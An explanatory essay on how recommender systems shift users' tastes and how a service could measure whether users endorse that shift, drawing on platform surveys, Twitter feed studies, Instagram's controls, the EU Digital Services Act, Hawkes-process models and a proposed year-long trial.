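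More data about Bob's and Diana's scores wouldn't remove the conflict, because it remains even when the system knows every reward function and how its actions change them, as Carroll and colleagues assume. Real companies know much less, and would have to estimate the scores of selves that don't exist yet from behaviour that may not reflect what those selves want.

Researchers can still settle some useful questions with formal models. They can show that an objective rewards a company for changing its users. They can also find cases in which a formula contradicts what every version of a person prefers, which is a good reason to reject the formula. And they can work out how much a company's conclusion depends on its choice of weights. In Mara's example, the change lost when her later self had a quarter of the weight and tied when it had half, so a company that claimed the change was good for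 her would have to defend giving her later self more than half.

The company cannot use such a calculation to determine which weight is correct. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously hopeful, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. A friend who knew Mara in January might enjoy clips with her in July and still bring her a documentary now and then. A service could do much the same if its designers accepted a small loss to either self, asked her before trying to change her tastes, and made the change easy to undo.

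## Can reflective endorsement be measured?

To find out whether a user endorses a change in her tastes, a service needs a question she can answer and some reason to trust her answer. Most company metrics cover single items, but a user could enjoy every clip she watches and still regret having become someone who watches little else.

Average ratings can hide this kind of regret. Suppose that in January she gives documentaries 4.5 stars out of 5 and clips 4, and documentaries make up 60% of what she watches. Her average rating is 4.3. By July she gives clips 4.5 and documentaries 3, and clips make up 90% of what she watches, so her average is 4.35. Her average has risen slightly, although she enjoys documentaries much less and might mind that a great deal.

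To endorse a preference trajectory, the whole course of a change in taste, users have to compare their earlier tastes with their later ones and know roughly what happened in between. It would be good evidence of endorsement if their answers stayed the same when the service reworded the question or asked it again a month later. The evidence would be stronger if they also acted on their answers when they had an easy way to do so.

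### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it measures | Whose answers are missing | How the service could influence the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey about one item | Opinion of something just seen | People who skip surveys or have left | By choosing the wording and the moment |
| Later regret | How an evening or a month looks from a distance | People who have forgotten it or never came back | By supplying a flattering account of it |
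| Stated wishes about the feed | What someone wants to see, or wants to learn to enjoy | People who have never thought about it | By suggesting the topics |
| Controls | A wish that someone has acted on | Nearly everyone who leaves the settings alone | By choosing the default or hiding the control |
| Choices after a break | What someone picks once mood and habit have faded | People who refuse a break, or like it and stay away | By sending notifications, or by arranging the first screen they see on return |

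Only the second and third need little adaptation to cover a change in taste, but companies have published more about the first and fourth.

### What platforms have learned from surveys

In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report on a day-long workshop of 18 people, with seven large platforms represented, and give the public evidence for what the participants said. They conclude that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back, but that platforms can retain more users by adding other signals, such as item quality scores and survey answers.

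The benefit can take months to appear. When YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower, viewing time had fallen 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Companies usually test a feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, so they could easily reject a change like this one.

Five of the seven platforms were already using item surveys. They ask a small random sample of users a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" and train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Random sampling is an advantage because a minority of heavy users produces most of the likes and comments. But one platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, which means they account for about 4% of the variation in those answers. That may be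 enough to improve a feed on average over millions of people, but it's a poor guide to what Mara thinks of a particular video.

The answers also depend on the question. People respond differently to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?", and it is hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube once responded by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial change to the ranking. Former Facebook employees have claimed that Facebook chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. That may have been a sensible way to reduce misinformation, but a company could use the same method to find a question that makes its users appear to endorse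 their tastes.

Broader questions come closer to endorsement of a trajectory, but the answers hardly move. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. This raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being from a group that had gone six months without the change. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size:

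n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,300

As in the experiments on political attitudes, a small average may also conceal a large effect on a few people.

Some platforms ask people about their last session when they start the next one. This gives people time to regret the session, but it misses those who stayed away because they regretted it. There is some evidence that people's opinions differ from their behaviour when they look back. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". But these are judgements about a post or a session, not about a change in preferences. Mara might regret last Tuesday's session because she was exhausted on Wednesday, yet have no wish to lose her taste for clips.

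### Asking people about their own Twitter feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that covered the screen while it collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked users questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter.

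People rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that people Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. Anyone who judged by use alone would think users strongly preferred the algorithm's selection.

The algorithm's tweets were also angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24), and people felt worse about the other side after reading them. Milli and colleagues then used the survey to simulate a feed, scoring each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and keeping the ten highest-scoring of about twenty. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's, but hostility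 fell mainly because the feed left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostile content fell sharply without the feed tilting further towards the reader's own side.

The simulated feed had only about twenty tweets to draw on, half of them picked by the algorithm, so a real platform might do better. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and answering questions about twenty tweets is tiring. The main limit for Mara's question is that the survey covered one moment. Milli and colleagues note that an algorithm also influences whom people follow over time, so it had partly shaped even the chronological feed. Someone could want every tweet in her feed because using the feed had changed her preferences.

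Later studies have gone beyond opinions of single posts. The study of X by Ziv Epstein and colleagues, mentioned earlier, used people's reported values, and Engadget reports that users who identified as Democrats saw more of the rage-bait. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment with roughly 20 million posts and weekly surveys of participants. It compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological one, and one that ranked toxic posts and very prolific posters lower. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making people enjoy the platform less. Weekly surveys could show how a person's opinion of her feed changes, but these asked about online dialogue, hostility between the parties and the experience of using the platform. Someone can enjoy a platform as much as before without having considered how it has changed her tastes.

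### Controls that few people use

A control has an advantage over a survey, because the person who uses it has to live with the result. Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of users used controls other than following accounts. The information from those who do is still valuable. Facebook found that including taps on the X in the corner of a post in its ranking raised scores on its "worth your time" survey by 3.3%. But some people use controls strategically, for example by reporting posts they want to hide from others.

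Leaving a setting unchanged doesn't show that a user approves of it. Internal Meta documents quoted in a court case show that when users had to opt in to hiding like counts, only 0.72% did so, but when the company hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. If the groups were otherwise alike, about a third of users would keep whichever setting the company chose. The other 65% presumably turned the counts back on, which suggests that many people will use a control if they dislike the default and can find the control. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold by making its controls more prominent.

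People may also misjudge whether a control works. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* cites evidence that placebo controls, which do nothing, can make users more satisfied, and that users may not notice even large effects of controls that do work. So even if Mara were satisfied with a "fewer clips" button, the service would have to check whether she was seeing fewer clips.

Instagram has lately made the most visible attempt to let people edit a recommender's inferences about their interests. In October 2025 it began testing Your Algorithm, which lists the topics inferred from a user's activity and lets the user remove some or type in others. PhoneArena's *Instagram is giving you the reins for its algorithm* (2025) describes the American launch that December, for short videos only, and mentions that Threads, Meta's text-based network, had begun taking requests in posts tagged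 "dear algo". When Instagram extended the feature to all English-speaking users, it also let them choose three top interests for 2026, according to Social Media Today's *Instagram Rolls Out Algorithm Control Option to All English-Speaking Users*. The feature reached the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. Bell (2026) points out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that users still can't ask it for more posts from accounts they follow. By the end of June Instagram was testing shortcuts to the feature within the feed, which Mangalam (2026), in *Instagram is testing a more convenient way to tune recommendations*, presents as a way to make adjusting recommendations easier.

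Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, conceded that under the older design "you don't really get to tell it what you want". Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, which quotes him, predicts that people won't use the new tool either. This prediction is a journalist's opinion, unsupported by usage figures, but the older evidence on controls makes it plausible.

Some workshop participants hoped that people would say more if they could use ordinary language. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) proposes a way to control recommenders with written requests. Mara could then write "I like the clips, but I don't want to lose my patience for long films", which no list of topics can express. Other participants doubted that people who won't press a button would write a sentence.

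### What European law requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except those run by micro and small enterprises, to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain and intelligible language. The explanation must cover at least the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change the parameters. Where a platform offers several ways of ordering items, users must be able to select and change their preferred one at any time, directly from the part of the interface where the ranking appears.

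Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines, those with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to assess things like someone's interests or behaviour.

These rules let users opt out of a personalised feed, and researchers could use the unprofiled option as a comparison feed in a trial. But a company can comply with both articles without asking users what they want to like, telling them how their tastes have changed, or checking whether they understood the explanation. Few people read terms and conditions, and the evidence on defaults suggests that few will switch to an option they have to look for.

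### Reading lasting value from return visits

If most people won't answer questions or change settings, a company could look for better evidence in their behavior. In the potato-chip model described earlier, the company couldn't tell wanted viewing from compulsive viewing by the length of a visit. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) uses the timing of later visits instead. The idea is that an evening of compulsive viewing makes a user more likely to return only for a short while, whereas an evening she valued makes her more likely to return for weeks.

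They model visits as a Hawkes process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a time. Seismologists use similar models for aftershocks. Write s for the time since a past visit:

rate of visits = μ + sum over past visits of [α₁β₁ exp(−β₁s) + α₂β₂ exp(−β₂s)]

Here μ is the rate at which a person would visit anyway. The first term in the brackets is the impulsive pull of a past visit, and the second is its lasting pull. Each α is the average number of extra visits that the corresponding pull produces, and each β sets how quickly that pull fades. β₁ is larger than β₂, so the impulsive pull fades faster. The two α values depend on how well the items in that visit match two hidden profiles of the user, one for what she finds moreish and one for what she finds useful.

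Suppose Mara's impulsive pull halves about every eight hours (β₁ = 2 per day) and her lasting pull about every two weeks (β₂ = 0.05 per day). With invented values for the rest, one evening has these effects:

| | α₁ | α₂ | Added visits per day, one day later | Added visits per day, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.084 | 0.0012 |
| Documentaries | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.028 | 0.0074 |

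An evening of clips and an evening of documentaries each lead directly to 0.35 extra visits on average, so a count of visits couldn't distinguish them. But the clips have three times as much effect as the documentaries the next day, and a sixth as much two weeks later. With enough visits, a company could infer the two profiles from the timing, then rank items by the useful one. Agarwal and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the data determine both parts uniquely. In tests on synthetic data, their method recovered the profiles and raised users' utility well above what ranking by engagement achieved.

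The synthetic users returned for the reasons the model assumes, but real users may not. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction, where someone may keep returning whatever the experience is like. The model also gives each user fixed profiles. If six months of clips gave Mara a durable taste for them, their pull would fade more slowly, and the method would treat this as evidence that clips were useful to her. The method might therefore serve her present taste better than ranking by clicks does, but it can't show whether she is glad to have that taste.

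A deliberate break has some of the same strengths and weaknesses. It can distinguish a lasting taste from a habit, but people can keep tastes they would rather lose. Letting Mara choose a feed for the month after the break would be more informative, because she would be choosing what she will be exposed to.

### Letting users steer the change

*What do you want to want?* (2022), a thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, simulates a recommender whose users each have a meta-preference, a wish about what to like. Users can send corrective feedback when the recommendations don't fit that wish, and the recommender adds this feedback to its prediction of their tastes. In the simulation, users' tastes then moved in the direction they wanted.

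The feedback made the recommender less accurate, because recommendations were no longer based only on what users already liked. It also made both recommendations and preferences much more alike. If real users behaved similarly, a service that helped everyone acquire the tastes they admire might have less variety than one that left their tastes alone. The simulated users knew what they wanted to want and reported it, whereas most real users don't touch the controls. The thesis presents the mechanism as only one part of a solution, because it accounts for nothing beyond each individual's satisfaction.

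### A trial with Mara

A video service could combine these instruments in a trial lasting about a year. Mara is one of several thousand new users who agree to take part.

| Step | What it shows | Standard it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Record her wishes in January | What she wants to keep or learn to enjoy, and which methods she objects to | Declared taste, her earlier self's endorsement, and how the change comes about |
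| Assign her feed at random | How much of any change the feed caused | Counterfactual baseline |
| Show her a fair summary in July | What she thinks of the change once she knows about it | Reflective endorsement |
| Ask again after a month's pause | Whether her opinion lasts away from the feed | Reflective endorsement |
| Let her revert | Whether she acts on her opinion | Reflective endorsement and present preference |

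In January the service asks Mara what she would like to enjoy in six months and which of her tastes she would be sorry to lose. It also asks for her consent. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that can predict a shift in someone's preferences should ask before causing it, and they compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about content. The service can't predict much about Mara in particular, but it can tell her that some feeds may change what she likes. Being asked about her tastes might itself influence her, so the service should leave out those questions for a random part of each group.

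The study then assigns people to the usual recommender, an even mix, or a feed guided by their January wishes. Every month, it tests the tastes of all three groups with the same even pairs as before.

The July summary is the hardest part to get right, because people partly construct their answers when someone asks. "You've discovered 400 new favourites" and "You've stopped watching documentaries" could both be accurate. Someone outside the company should write the summary. It should tell Mara what the service showed her and when, what she picked from the even pairs, and what people on the other feeds came to like. She should also be able to correct it. In Ashton and Franklin's example, a service infers that a user likes 1970s musicals, and if the user says this is wrong, it treats the viewing as an anomaly. Half the participants could get a version that starts with what they gained, and the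 other half could get one that starts with what they lost. If the two halves gave very different answers, those answers would depend heavily on the wording.

After a month away from the service, Mara answers the same questions again and chooses a feed. The company should randomly vary which feed is preselected, because many people keep the default. She can switch her feed back in a second, but her old taste may take months to return, if it ever does. The company therefore needs to ask her again in the winter, when she has had time to find out whether it has returned.

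Suppose 600 people had the usual recommender and acquired a taste for clips, and 400 of them answered both in January and after the pause:

| | Approves after the pause | Disapproves after the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted the change in January | 160 | 60 |
| Didn't want it in January | 140 | 40 |

The company could announce that 75% of those who answered (300 out of 400) endorse their new taste. But if all 200 of the missing people would have disapproved, the figure would be 50%, and if they would all have approved, it would be 83%. Only 160 people, or 40% of those who answered, approved both in January and afterwards. Another 140 approved only afterwards, and the trial's results can't determine whether their January or their later opinion should prevail.

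The 75% also needs a comparison. If three quarters of people on the even mix also endorse the tastes they ended up with, endorsement gives the company no reason to prefer its usual feed. The company can learn more by asking each group to judge the other's taste as well as its own. Suppose people on the usual feed think it is fine to have lost interest in documentaries, and people on the even mix think it would be a pity. Because the company assigned the feeds at random, it would know that the feeds had changed the standards people use to judge their tastes. It still wouldn't know which group was judging well, since one group may have learned something about clips that the other hasn't, or may only have grown used to them.

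These steps also don't show whether clips are good for Mara's sleep, or how her choices affect other people. The feed that Twitter users said they wanted still included attacks on the other side. The company also has to show a feed to the 200 people who never answered, without knowing what they would have endorsed.
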